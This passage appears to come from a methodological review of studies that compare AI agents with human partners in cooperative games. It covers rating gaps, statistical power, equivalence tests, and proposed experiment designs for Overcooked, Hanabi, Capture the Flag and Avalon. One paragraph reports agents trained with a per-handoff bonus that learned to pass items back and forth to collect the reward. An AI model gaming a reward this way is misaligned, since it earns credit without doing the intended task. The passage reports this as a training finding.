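Ten raters would be enough to detect Rainbow's gap but would usually miss Piers's. Any significant gap they found for Piers would be a large overestimate, because a t-test on ten differences is significant only if the observed d is at least 0.72, about three times the value that Attig and colleagues found with 94 students.

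*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) combines 146 studies of two-party interactions in which the agents performed about as well as the people. The samples averaged 164 participants and ranged from 8 to 945. If everyone meets both kinds of partner and the ratings are independent, a study of 164 people can detect a d as small as about 0.22, measured against the spread of each person's difference between the two ratings. If half meet a person and half meet an agent, the smallest detectable d is about 0.44, measured against the spread of the ratings themselves.

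The human baseline sometimes has a much smaller sample than the rest of the study. In the Overcooked experiment by Sarkar and colleagues, only eight players played with the expert human, after playing with all four agents. Their extra practice would tend to raise the expert's scores, so it can't explain why the CoMeDi agent did better. But with eight players, a single bad game could noticeably change the human average. Sarkar and colleagues also used an unpaired t-test, which treats the expert's teammates as a separate group even though the same eight people had played with the agents. A paired test on those eight would have accounted for each player's skill.

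Small studies often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, because it doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve. With ten teams that each play with two partners, the test works like this:

1. Subtract each team's result with one partner from its result with the other.
2. Rank the ten differences from 1 to 10 by size, ignoring whether they are positive or negative.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences.
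4. Work out how often a total at least this extreme would occur if every difference were equally likely to be positive or negative.

Ten differences can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of signs. The most extreme results are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p value is 2/1,024 ≈ 0.002, however large the advantage. With five teams, the minimum is 2/32 ≈ 0.06, so the test can never be significant at the 5% level.

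In the one-person, one-agent part of Sheng and Paleja's study, ten people averaged 251.4 with the new agent and 173.7 with GAMMA in a kitchen called Pipeline. The p value was .0039 after a Holm correction doubled it, so the original value was the minimum possible for ten differences, and all ten people must have scored higher with the new agent. The p value would be the same whether they did so by 5 points or 100, so the averages are needed too.

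### Showing that there is no gap

A non-significant difference in ratings doesn't show that players rate an agent as highly as a person, because any gap can be non-significant in a small enough study. Lakens (2017) calls treating it as evidence of equivalence a common mistake and recommends an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the smallest gap that would matter, Δ. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of Δ or more in the person's favour and the other to rule out a gap of Δ or more in the agent's favour. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −Δ and Δ.

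Suppose that a gap of less than half a point doesn't matter. The 90% interval for Piers's cooperativity gap runs from about 0.10 to 0.57. Piers was rated significantly below the person, and the equivalence test fails because the gap could be more than half a point. The interval for the teaming gap runs from about 0.03 to 0.40, which is entirely below half a point, so the same test succeeds.

But that success is misleading because it depends on the students' ratings of themselves. Without those ratings, the gap is 0.40, and the standard error would have to be below about 0.06 for the interval to stay under 0.5. That is less than half the standard error for cooperativity, so the test would almost certainly fail. A person and an agent can look equivalent on any questionnaire that includes enough questions unrelated to the partner.

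The choice of Δ matters just as much, since Piers would pass on both questionnaires with a Δ of 1 point and fail on both with 0.3. Researchers should therefore choose Δ before they see the data. Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) explain several ways to choose it in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*. For game partners, it would be sensible to ask how large a gap must be to change whom people want to play with. In the Coins experiment by McKee and colleagues, one extra point of warmth raised the chance of choosing an agent again from 50% to about 68%, so half a point would raise it to about 59%. A developer who cares about a change of nine percentage points in that chance should use a Δ smaller than half a point.

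Equivalence tests can also need more participants than people expect. With a Δ of 0.5 and the spread of answers in the Hanabi study, researchers would need about 70 independent raters for 80% power if there were no true gap, and about 135 if the true gap were 0.2. Ten raters would be too few, because their 90% interval would extend about 0.8 points either side of the estimate and could not fit between −0.5 and 0.5.

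Mutzner and colleagues used this kind of test with a Δ of five tokens, so they could conclude that any label effect in their mixed groups was small, not just that they hadn't found one.

### Which agents the Hanabi gaps describe

The main limit of the Hanabi study is that Rainbow had trained only with Piers. As Attig and colleagues point out, an agent that trains with one partner typically plays well with that partner and makes more mistakes with others. Rainbow's gap of 1.67 points therefore applies to one narrowly trained agent, not to learned agents in general. Some of the highest teamwork ratings in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* went to learned agents.

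Piers isn't typical of all rule-based agents either. Its strategies come from human play, which probably made it easier to understand. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) describes other programs that treat each hint as a coded message to all the other players. They average more than 24 points out of 25 in games with four or five players who all know the code. A person who didn't know the code wouldn't know what the hints meant, and would presumably rate such a program far below Piers.

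The gaps also include any label effect, and one of a third of a point would be enough to produce Piers's entire cooperativity gap.

Finally, students played with both agents in the same session. Those who played with Rainbow first may have been relieved to get Piers next and rated it more generously. Comparing Piers's ratings from students who played with it first and those who played with it second would show whether this happened, although each group would have only about half the students.

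## Two people and one agent in a three-player kitchen game

In the Hanabi study, each student played with a person or an agent, but never with both at once. Sheng and Paleja put two people and one agent in the same kitchen and had each person rate both teammates. To their knowledge, their May 2026 experiment is the first Overcooked-AI study with two human teammates and one machine. They ran it mainly to test a new way of training agents, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS). The human ratings were secondary, and the study would need several changes to give a sound human baseline.

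### How Influence-Based Team Steering works

IBTS addresses a problem that gets worse as teams grow. In a three-player kitchen called Pipeline, the players do well if each takes one job and they pass items along a line. Sheng and Paleja wrote a simple set of rules for this. Two standard training methods averaged 105.1 and 121.3 points, which were 68% and 63% less than the rules scored, so the rules must have scored about 330.

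Sheng and Paleja (2026) explain the difficulty in *Influence-Salient Coordination Shaping for Scalable Cooperative MARL*, a workshop paper on the first part of the method. Putting an onion on a counter may be worth nothing until a teammate picks it up. Early in training the teammate rarely does, so the agent has little reason to keep trying.

IBTS therefore rewards actions that open opportunities for teammates. Training starts with five teams of agents, each playing among themselves. At every step, the program works out which action would change the kitchen most, judging by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then estimates the chance that a teammate will take that action within the next four steps. It makes this estimate twice, with and without knowing what the agent has just done:

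influence bonus = average over teammates of max(P(follow-up | kitchen, agent's action) − P(follow-up | kitchen), 0)

Suppose an agent puts down an onion, which raises one teammate's chance of following up from 20% to 50% and leaves the other's unchanged. The bonus is the average change, (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15, so the agent gets no credit for something a teammate would have done anyway. A second bonus, for actions that are unusual among the five teams, discourages them from all settling on the same routine.

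Rewarding agents for every handoff, a simpler method, worked worse than giving no bonus. In three-player Pipeline, agents trained that way averaged 48.0 points, and some learned to pass items back and forth to collect the reward. Agents with no bonus averaged 105.1, and agents with the influence bonus averaged 155.5. Lengthening the four-step window to seven steps lowered average scores by about a third, probably because the teammate's action then often had little to do with the agent's.

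The next stage is to train a second program to recognise the five teams. Its input is the last 20 steps of play, including each player's position and what they are holding, and its output is the probability p(m) that the play came from team m. For an unfamiliar team, these probabilities show which known team the current play most resembles.

In the last stage, a new agent trains with partners from the five teams and earns a bonus for moving the play towards the better ones. Each team has a quality score S(m) between 0 and 1, based on its results. The quality of the current play is:

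Q = Σ p(m) × S(m)

The agent receives a bonus equal to half of any increase in Q over the next ten steps, with no penalty if Q falls. Suppose there are only two known teams, with quality scores of 1.0 and 0.2. If the probability that the play is the better team's rises from 30% to 50%, Q rises from 0.44 to 0.60 and the bonus is 0.08. Sheng and Paleja train one such agent for each position in the team, then train a single agent to imitate them all so that it can play in any position.

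None of this requires recordings of people. But the agent can steer only towards patterns that the five teams discovered, and people may prefer a different one. With simulated partners in three-player Pipeline, the agent averaged 148.3 points, less than half the score of the hand-written rules.

### The experiment and its scores

Thirty people aged 20 to 35 took part. Ten played alone with an agent, and the other 20 formed ten pairs that each played with one agent at a time. Everyone played with three agents: IBTS, GAMMA and MEP, which trains with partners rewarded for behaving differently from one another. Sheng and Paleja left out the agent from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, which had outperformed GAMMA and MEP, because it chooses from ready-made high-level actions while the others control every step. Excluding it is reasonable when comparing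 training methods, but it means that IBTS was not compared with the strongest recent competitor.

With each agent, participants played one game in Forced Coordination, one in Pipeline and one in Asymmetric Advantages, then filled in a questionnaire. The order of the agents was random. Players could not talk. Each game lasted 400 steps and advanced only when every player had chosen a move, so the agents gained nothing from being fast.

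IBTS had a statistically significant lead in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size:

| Average score | IBTS | MEP | GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 (p = .035) | 423.0 (p = .035) |
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 (p = .039) | 173.7 (p = .0039) |

The p values compare each rival with IBTS and include a Holm correction for the two comparisons in each row.

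These scores include more than the 20 points for each delivery; otherwise, the average over ten games would always be an even whole number. The game also gave 3 points for each onion put in a pot and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, so a complete soup was worth 3 × 3 + 5 + 20 = 34 points. In Forced Coordination, the three-player teams with IBTS made the equivalent of about 14 soups, compared with 12.8 for MEP and 12.4 for GAMMA, which is a useful but modest lead.

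The three-player result is also less secure than it looks, because Sheng and Paleja corrected for having two rivals in each kitchen but not for having three kitchens. Their corrected p value of .035 implies that the smaller of the two original values was about .0175. Correcting for all six three-player comparisons would raise it to about .105, which is not significant. Their correction is fine for the claim that IBTS helps in Forced Coordination, but the stricter one is more appropriate for the broader claim that it helps teams with two people. The two-player lead over GAMMA would still be significant under the stricter correction, at about .012.

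Simulations had predicted the clearest gains in Pipeline for both team sizes. With real people, the two-player gain appeared there, but the significant three-player gain appeared in Forced Coordination. Ten teams are too few to tell whether the Forced Coordination gain is a real effect that the simulations missed or partly luck.

Practice could also have contributed. Forced Coordination came first in each set of three games, and participants had practised only in Pipeline or Asymmetric Advantages, so each team's first agent played with people who had never seen that kitchen. Ten teams cannot be divided evenly among three starting agents, and a random draw may be quite uneven. If playing first lowered a team's score by 60 points, and five teams started with MEP but only two with IBTS, practice alone would put IBTS ahead by 60 × (5 − 2) / 10 = 18 points, a large part of its 44-point lead over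 MEP.

### The ratings of people and agents

Players in the three-player games trusted their human teammate more than the agents, including IBTS, which scored highest in Forced Coordination. Among the agents, IBTS was generally rated favourably. Sheng and Paleja chart the averages but report no statistical test of the gap between people and agents. They conclude that better performance may not be enough to close the trust gap. They may well be right, but several other features of the study could produce such a gap.

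The two people played all nine games together, while each agent played only three. After the first agent, players had played three games with each teammate, but by the last questionnaire they had played nine with the person and three with the agent. People may trust a partner more simply because they know what to expect, which would favor the human teammate.

Researchers could use the existing data to compare a person and an agent after equal time together, by looking only at answers from the first questionnaire. Because players rated the same person three times, researchers could also check whether those ratings rose steadily with practice or changed depending on the agent. If people rated their human teammate higher in the games with GAMMA than in those with IBTS, regardless of order, a weak agent was probably making the human look better.

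The human teammate could also communicate in ways the agent could not. Nine of the ten pairs played in person, and Sheng and Paleja did not control nonverbal cues, so players could nod, point or groan at each other. This matters less for comparing IBTS with MEP, because pairs could use these cues whichever agent they played with, but it gives people an advantage over all three agents.

Separating the players is practical. The virtual-reality experiment in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* put participants in separate soundproof rooms, while a hidden experimenter played the supposed AI. All-human teams still outscored the others in rounds when nobody could communicate (p = .0016), so removing the extra channel might not remove a gap, but it would show how much of it remains.

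Players also knew which teammate was the machine, so the gap includes any label effect.

The questionnaire is better than most in that it has two versions of six statements about fluency and trust, one about "human teammates" and one about "AI teammates". These statements cover whether the teammate was trustworthy, reliable and predictable, and committed to the task, and whether the player felt comfortable depending on them. But another 11 statements, mostly on satisfaction and the division of work, have only one version, so a player who agrees with "I had to carry the weight to make the team better" could be complaining about either teammate.

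Some of these statements come from two-player research. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, players reported whether they "felt synchronized" with their teammate's actions, which is clear when there is only one teammate. Sheng and Paleja kept the singular "teammate" in a game where each player had two teammates. Only statements with matching versions can show a rating gap.

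### The missing all-human team

No team in the study had three people, so the human teammate is a baseline for ratings but not for scores. Nobody knows whether IBTS's score of 479.1 is good, because that depends on what three people would have averaged in the same kitchen. An average of 520 would mean IBTS closed about half the gap between MEP and a person, while 460 would mean it was already better than a person.

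Some results suggest that people are good at this game when they have time to think. In two-player Pipeline, IBTS averaged 231.7 with simulated partners and 251.4 with people. In three-player Forced Coordination, the best all-agent team in Sheng and Paleja's training experiments scored 417, and two people averaged more than that with each of the three agents. The settings may have differed, but a third person could plausibly have done very well. For the hand-written Pipeline rules, people also thought of a strategy that the learned agents had not found.

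An earlier study shows how much an all-human group can change the picture. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate*, randomly assigned 60 people to three-member teams that sent police, fire and hazardous-materials crews to emergencies in a simulated city. There were ten teams of each kind:

| Team | Score | Perceived team cognition, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | Lowest | 74.82 |
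| Two people and one AI | Higher | 43.78 |
| One person and two AIs | About the same as with one AI | 43 |

Perceived team cognition is how well members feel they share an understanding of the team and its work. The two kinds of mixed team barely differed in score or perceived team cognition, but mixed teams scored much higher than all-human teams and reported much lower perceived team cognition. Without the all-human teams for comparison, adding an AI would have seemed to change very little.

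The drop should be interpreted cautiously because the survey asked about things such as listening skills, and the AIs could not use the chat. But only a study with an all-human group could have found either gap. In the kitchen experiment, the agents' lower trust ratings could accompany scores either above or below those of a human team, and a developer would face a very different problem in each case.

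### A better version of the study

The main change would be to put a person and the agents in the same seat with the same two teammates. Ana and Ben would play three games with each of three partners:

| Set of games | Ana's seat | Ben's seat | Third seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | Ben | Cleo, a stranger |
| B | Ana | Ben | IBTS |
| C | Ana | Ben | MEP |

Replacing GAMMA with Cleo keeps the session at nine games, which took about an hour in the original. Ana and Ben would play the same number of games with Cleo as with IBTS, and comparing those games would give the difference in scores and ratings. During sets B and C, Cleo could play elsewhere with agents from outside the study, so that she gets as much practice as the others.

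In a kitchen like Forced Coordination, a player's position limits which jobs they can do. McNeese and colleagues always gave a lone AI the hazardous-materials role, which makes teams easier to compare but doesn't show how the AI would do in other roles. It would be better to assign the third seat to each of the three positions in a third of the groups. Three partners can appear in six orders, giving 6 × 3 = 18 combinations of order and position. Using each combination equally often would prevent practice or an easy position from favouring one partner. Everyone should also practise in all three kitchens before the first game, and the order of the kitchens should vary.

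All the players would sit in separate rooms and see their teammates only as coloured cooks. Half the groups would learn before each set whether the third player was a person or an agent. The others would know only that it could be either. Because the game waits for everyone to move, players could recognize an agent that always responds instantly. The original games took three to six minutes, or roughly half a second to a second per step, so the program could copy the delays of real players. The players who had not been told would guess what the third player was only after the last questionnaire.

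**Number of teams.** Using each of the 18 combinations once with labels and once without takes 36 groups, or 108 people. The published p values suggest that the score difference between two partners varies by very roughly 50 to 60 points from team to team. With that much variation, a study of 36 groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 26 points, or three-quarters of a soup. With 72 groups, the detectable gap would fall to about 18 points, or half a soup. The detectable gaps would probably be larger in practice, since human partners differ from one another more than copies of one agent do.

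The smaller version is reasonably realistic. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a plan for 100 people to play a game alone and with each of four types of agent. But 36 groups, with 18 on each side, would be too few to reliably detect the label effect unless it was very large. Researchers who cannot afford more groups should make all of them blind if they mainly want to improve the agent.

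Players would rate each teammate separately on every questionnaire statement, including those about enjoyment and the division of work. "Reliable and predictable" should become two statements, because an agent that always makes the same mistake is predictable but not reliable. Ana and Ben would also rate each other after every set. If Ana rates Ben lower when the agent joins them, the agent may be disrupting the relationship between the two people, which ratings of the agent alone would not show.

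**Analysis.** The 2026 plan for 100 players uses a mixed-effects model that compares agents relative to each person's own level, so that a strong player does not make one agent look better. In the three-player study, Ana and Ben share every score, so the model should give each pair one level:

score = kitchen + partner + order + position + the pair's own level + random error

The plan also calls for ten instances of each type of agent, which is sensible because a single agent might be unusually easy or hard to play with. Researchers would average Ana's and Ben's ratings before comparing partners.

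A simpler option is to keep the original design and add a few games with a third person at the end, much as Sarkar and colleagues had eight of their players finish with a human expert. The players would have had more practice by then, which would favour the person's teams, so the result would be convincing if the agent's teams still scored higher. If the person's teams scored higher, researchers would need the full version to find out why.

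## Group games in which agents matched or beat human partners

In the three-player kitchen game, people trusted their human teammate more than the agents. A few other group games have had the opposite result. The best-known is a Capture the Flag tournament that the AI laboratory DeepMind described in a 2018 preprint and in *Science* in 2019.

### The Capture the Flag tournament

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Two teams have five minutes to carry each other's flag back to their own base as often as they can. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. The map changes from game to game.

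Thirty agents learned the game together over about 450,000 games. The program chose each agent's teammate and opponents from other agents of similar skill, so no agent could develop a routine that worked only with a copy of itself. When DeepMind had trained agents in fixed pairs, some stopped contributing. In *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019), Jaderberg said that one agent could "just sit in the corner and do nothing".

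Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in the human test, in five tournaments of eight. After two warm-up games against scripted bots, each person played seven games with randomly chosen teammates and opponents, who could be people, the finished agents or a simpler version of the agents. Players did not know which was which and could not communicate.

Pairs of people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. People beat pairs of agents only when partnered with an agent, and even then they had a 5% chance of winning. Lu reports that these mixed pairs also did better than pairs of people.

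Although four players take part, each has only one teammate, so the tournament does not show how an agent works with two human teammates. The agents' advantage may shrink in bigger teams. According to Alphr's *Google DeepMind's AI is becoming adept at team eSports*, agents had a 74% chance of winning in teams of two but a 65% chance in teams of four.

Jaderberg and colleagues also estimated each player's strength using Elo ratings, a method from chess. They calculated a team's chance of winning as:

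P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the sum of the team's ratings minus the sum of its opponents' ratings. If two teams are equal, replacing a person with an agent rated 200 points higher raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 76%, whoever the other teammate is. Elo ratings of this kind therefore rest on the assumption that a player is equally useful to every partner. A study of teamwork needs to test that assumption, so the results for particular pairings are better evidence.

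### What the survey found

Participants also rated the agents "more collaborative than human participants", according to *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own post about the published study. Lu reports that players preferred AI teammates. Wojciech Czarnecki, one of the researchers, suggested that this was because the agents were more goal-directed and cooperative.

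Neither the post nor the 2018 preprint with its long supplement gives the survey question, the answer options or the average ratings, so the direction of the rating gap is known but not its size. The *Science* article has its own supplement, which is the first place to look for a figure. With 40 independent raters who each judged both kinds of partner, a survey would have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised gap of about 0.44, so a moderate preference could have been statistically significant. The report that one group's ratings were higher doesn't show whether the difference was significant.

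It is also unclear which agents the players rated. Lu writes that DeepMind delayed the agents' reactions by 267 milliseconds to disguise them. But the preprint doesn't mention a delay in its tournament, and DeepMind's post describes the delayed agents as part of a further study. The 16-flag difference was already in the preprint, so it probably comes from games with the faster agents. If the survey came from games with the delayed agents, the best-known score and rating are for different agents.

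### Good teammates or good shots?

The agents had large individual advantages, though not in everything:

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging accuracy | 80% | 48% |
| Average time from seeing an opponent to trying to tag them | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Share of tags made at long range | 0.5% | 17% |

A partner who keeps sending opponents back to base is helpful even if they ignore their teammates. Players who called the agents collaborative may have been rating the agents' skill or their own pleasure in winning. In the Hanabi study by Attig and colleagues, even a 14-statement cooperativity scale correlated strongly with how competent a partner seemed, so answers to a single question about collaboration probably would too.

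To test how much the agents' aim contributed to their results, DeepMind randomly discarded some of their tags in games against scripted bots. With their accuracy reduced to near human level, the agents still won more often than people did, but their average lead in flags was similar. Better aim therefore seems to explain much of their winning margin.

Agents with a 267-millisecond delay made about as many tags as people did. Strong human players still won only 21% of games against them, and intermediate players won 12%, so speed and aim can't fully explain the agents' wins. Teamwork could explain the rest, but so could individual skill at finding a way through an unfamiliar maze.

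The ban on communication helped disguise the agents, but it also kept people from using a skill they are good at. In a separate test, two professional game testers could talk freely while playing against two agents on one fixed map. According to IEEE Spectrum, the testers learned to beat the agents after six hours by communicating precisely, studying the agents' movements and avoiding the routes they preferred. On maps that changed every game, the testers won only 25% of the time even after 12 hours of practice, so talking did not make people better than the agents in general. But the human baseline in the survey was a stranger who could not speak, and a partner who could say "I'll defend" might have earned a higher rating.

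### Why Capture the Flag is more forgiving than Hanabi

It helps to think of a team's result as having three parts:

team result = A's own contribution + B's own contribution + effect of coordination

In Capture the Flag, a player can contribute a lot without coordinating with teammates. One player can fetch a flag alone, and a tag helps the team even if no teammate notices it. In Hanabi, a hint does nothing until a partner uses it, and if one player means "keep this card" but the other understands "play this card", the team can lose a life. An agent with an unfamiliar style of play is therefore much less of a problem in Capture the Flag.

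Coordination still matters because a team can't score unless its own flag is at its base, and nobody protects that flag if both players attack. But a player can see that the base is empty and go back to defend it without a pre-agreed signal.

Researchers disagreed about whether the agents were collaborating. In The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019), Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech argued that the agents were only responding to events in the game and that "strategy and coordination in Quake are simple". Jaderberg replied that an agent will wait in the opponents' base for the next flag to appear, which makes sense only if it relies on its teammates. Both points can be right, because the waiting agent needs its teammate to bring the current flag home, but the teammate would do that anyway and doesn't have to understand why the agent is waiting.

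MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* describes a 2021 study of two-player Hanabi, where understanding a partner matters more. People played with a learned agent and a rule-based one without knowing which was which. The learned agent did not improve scores, and people found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well. The study had no human partner, but it shows that a good result doesn't automatically produce a good rating, so the Capture the Flag survey may reflect more than whether players won.

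### A silent agent in a game of hidden roles

Another 2019 study, *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues), compared the agent DeepRole with people playing the same seat in five-player games of Avalon. Three players belong to the Resistance and two are Spies. Only the Spies and one Resistance player, Merlin, know who is on which side. The players vote on whom to send on each mission, and a Spy on a mission can secretly make it fail. The Resistance needs three successful missions, but it still loses if a Spy called the Assassin then correctly guesses who Merlin is. Avalon is only partly cooperative, and the main difficulty is working out who one's teammates are.

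DeepRole learned through self-play. During a game, it keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible ways to assign the roles. After each event, it updates them roughly like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the observed actions under that assignment

The agent also sets the probability of any impossible assignment to zero. For example, if Ana and Ben go on the first mission and it fails, at least one of them must be a Spy, which rules out 18 of the 60 assignments. It combines these probabilities with a search for the moves most likely to win.

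People played with DeepRole on ProAvalon, a website for Avalon players. They knew which players were agents and could chat, but DeepRole neither wrote messages nor read them. With four people in the other seats, the fifth player's side won this often:

| Fifth player's role | DeepRole | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 60.0% (80 games) | 48.1% |
| Resistance | 51.4% (37 games) | 40.3% |
| Spy | 67.4% (43 games) | 59.7% |

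Serrino and colleagues conclude that people were better off with DeepRole as a teammate than with another person. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the top row, because Spies win more often than the Resistance, and DeepRole happened to be a Spy in 54% of its games, whereas people were Spies in 40% of theirs. If DeepRole had been a Spy 40% of the time and had won at the same rate in each role, its overall win rate would have been 0.6 × 51.4 + 0.4 × 67.4 = 57.8%. Its lead would then fall from 11.9 to 9.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.7, and would no longer be statistically significant (p ≈ .09).

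DeepRole was probably at least as useful as an average player on the site. In much larger samples with four DeepRole agents in the other seats, a fifth DeepRole won 46.9% of the time and a person won 38.8%. But that comparison measures how well a player fits in with agents rather than with people. The paper also doesn't report randomly assigning people to games with or without the agent, so the two groups may have differed in skill.

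DeepRole's silence makes its result more surprising, since conversation is a large part of Avalon. Silence may also have helped, because a Spy who says nothing can't get caught in a lie. The study reports only win rates, so it doesn't show whether people enjoyed having a silent teammate.

### Mixed reactions to OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a battle game between two teams of five. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of OpenAI's agents, beat some of the world's best players. OpenAI also showed a cooperative match in which each team had two people and three agents. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that 18,689 people then tried a similar mode online.

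The Dota 2 personality Sheever enjoyed playing in the match. In a comment that OpenAI published, she described how an agent sacrificed its character to help her, apparently assuming that she knew what she was doing. She said that she didn't, but that "he believed in me", which was rare among human teammates. This might be a pleasant side effect of self-play, which teaches an agent to expect a skilled partner.

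The World Economic Forum's *An AI taught itself to play a video game* contrasts the Capture the Flag ratings with the more mixed reactions of other players. Their comments illustrate what people notice in a teammate, but they can't be used to measure a gap between ratings of agents and humans, because nobody collected matching ratings of human partners. The players also knew which teammates were machines, and many had chosen to try them. The score of the cooperative match can't be used to compare agents with human partners either, because both teams had three agents.

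### Language-model agents in groups of people

Hidden-role games have become a popular test for language-model agents because these agents can join the conversation, which DeepRole had to ignore. Few of the studies from 2025 and 2026 include a human baseline. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares agents with other agents in a game like Among Us, where a crew tries to identify an impostor. *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) had no human participants because of time and cost. All the players in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) are language models.

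In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026), people judged agents more competent, persuasive and socially useful after a new kind of training, but this compares the agents only with each other.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) is the closest recent study to a human baseline. Its agent, GRAIL, plays six-player Avalon with four Good players, two Evil players and no special roles. A language model writes GRAIL's messages and assesses whether the conversation makes each player look more or less suspicious. A separate probability model, trained on more than 100,000 past games, combines these assessments with votes and mission results. GRAIL approves a group for a mission only if it estimates that each member is more likely Good than Evil.

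The human study had 44 participants and 15 sessions. In each session, two people played as Evil and one as Good, alongside three Good agents. The three people played two games in random order, one with copies of GRAIL and one with agents based on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Nobody told them that any players were machines.

The Good team won 10 of 15 games with GRAIL and 4 of 15 with o4-mini (p = .054). The paper's abstract calls GRAIL the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study, which refers to its results against human opponents. No game had a person in GRAIL's place, so it is unknown whether a Good team of four people would have won more or less often than the 67% achieved with GRAIL.

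After each game, participants rated Good players from 1 to 5 on two statements, one about contributing to the team's success and one about making helpful suggestions or comments. GRAIL clearly beat o4-mini on both. Its advantage over people was less certain:

| GRAIL compared with human players | One-tailed p | Approximate two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to success | .105 | .21 |
| Helpful comments | .035 | .07 |

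The abstract's statement that GRAIL received higher ratings than human teammates is too strong. Rahimirad and colleagues expected GRAIL to do better and used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. A study of rating gaps should test for a difference in either direction, and neither difference is significant in a two-tailed test. The paper's later description of GRAIL as approaching human-level performance is fairer.

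Each Good team also had only one person, so the human baseline consists of ratings from opponents, the Evil players. Opponents can judge who helped the Good team, but they don't experience depending on that player. The disguise may not have worked well either, because Rahimirad and colleagues say the GRAIL agents' repetitive messages made them easy for people to detect.

A better experiment would put two people and two agents on the Good team, so that each person could rate a human teammate and the agents after the same game. Adding games with four people on the Good team would provide the missing baseline for win rates.

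### What the favourable cases have in common

Four features seem to accompany a small or reversed gap between human and agent partners: players can do useful work separately, the agent is very skilled, people don't know that it is an agent, and the team needs few shared conventions. Capture the Flag had all four. No study varied these features one at a time, so this pattern across a handful of studies is untested.

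| Game | Agent compared with people | Useful work alone | Identity hidden during play | Need for conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Better scores and ratings | A lot | Yes | Low |
| Avalon with DeepRole | Probably similar or better win rate | Some | No | Fairly low |
| Avalon with GRAIL | No clear rating gap | Some | Yes, but detectable | Moderate |
| Three-player Overcooked | Lower trust ratings | Depends on the kitchen | No | Moderate |
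| Two-player Hanabi | Lower ratings, especially for the learned agent | Very little | Until just before rating | High |

The entries for useful work and conventions are judgements based on the rules, and someone else might fill them in differently.

Skill and easily divided work don't fully explain the earlier results. In Dash and Dine, a highly skilled machine at first made its teams worse, so skill alone is not enough. In the emergency-response game that McNeese and colleagues studied, the work was easy to divide, but teams with AI members had only better scores, not better ratings. Easily divided work may therefore help scores more than ratings.

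Piers, a rule-based Hanabi agent, received ratings close to a person's even though Hanabi depends heavily on conventions. This is probably because Piers's strategies came from human play. Games that depend on conventions may therefore be a problem only for agents that don't use the same conventions as their partners.

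## Finding the cause of a rating gap

Unfamiliar conventions are only one possible reason players rate an agent below a human partner. Suppose a Hanabi player hints at a card that is ready to play, and the agent discards it. The player might conclude that the agent is bad at the game, that it acts unpredictably, that it doesn't know what such a hint usually means, or that it ignores its partner. Any of these conclusions would lower the rating, but a developer would have to fix each problem differently.

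### Six possible causes

To identify a cause, researchers can change one thing about the game or the partner and see whether the rating gap shrinks:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lower skill | Compare the agent with human partners who play equally well | The gap disappears |
| Unpredictable actions | Make the agent choose consistently, not at random, between equally good moves | The agent's ratings rise but its scores don't |
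| Missing conventions | Give players a short guide to what the agent's actions mean | The agent's ratings rise although it follows the same strategy |
| Failure to adapt | Compare two versions of the agent that differ only in whether they respond to the partner | The responsive version has a smaller gap |
| No way to communicate | Allow chat in some games and ban it in others, with both kinds of partner | The gap is smaller when nobody can chat |
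| Outcome of the game | Assign easy and hard games at random, with both kinds of partner | Players rate the same partner higher after easy games |

These tests work best if players don't know which partner is the machine, because otherwise any label effect stays in the gap.

A change that raises the agent's rating may raise human partners' ratings just as much, so researchers need to measure both. Suppose people rate human partners 5.5 and the agent 4.0. When people have a guide to each partner's conventions, the ratings rise to 5.6 and 4.8. The gap falls from 1.5 to 0.8, so not knowing the conventions accounts for about 0.7 points of the original gap.

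The contributions of different causes may not add up to the whole gap. For example, if a player finds an agent unpredictable because its conventions are unfamiliar, a guide to those conventions and a more consistent agent might each remove the same 0.7 points.

The evidence on these causes comes from two-player teams, and most of the studies compare agents only with one another. Those studies can show why people prefer one agent to another, but the same causes may not explain the rating gap between agents and human partners.

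### Similar scores, different ratings

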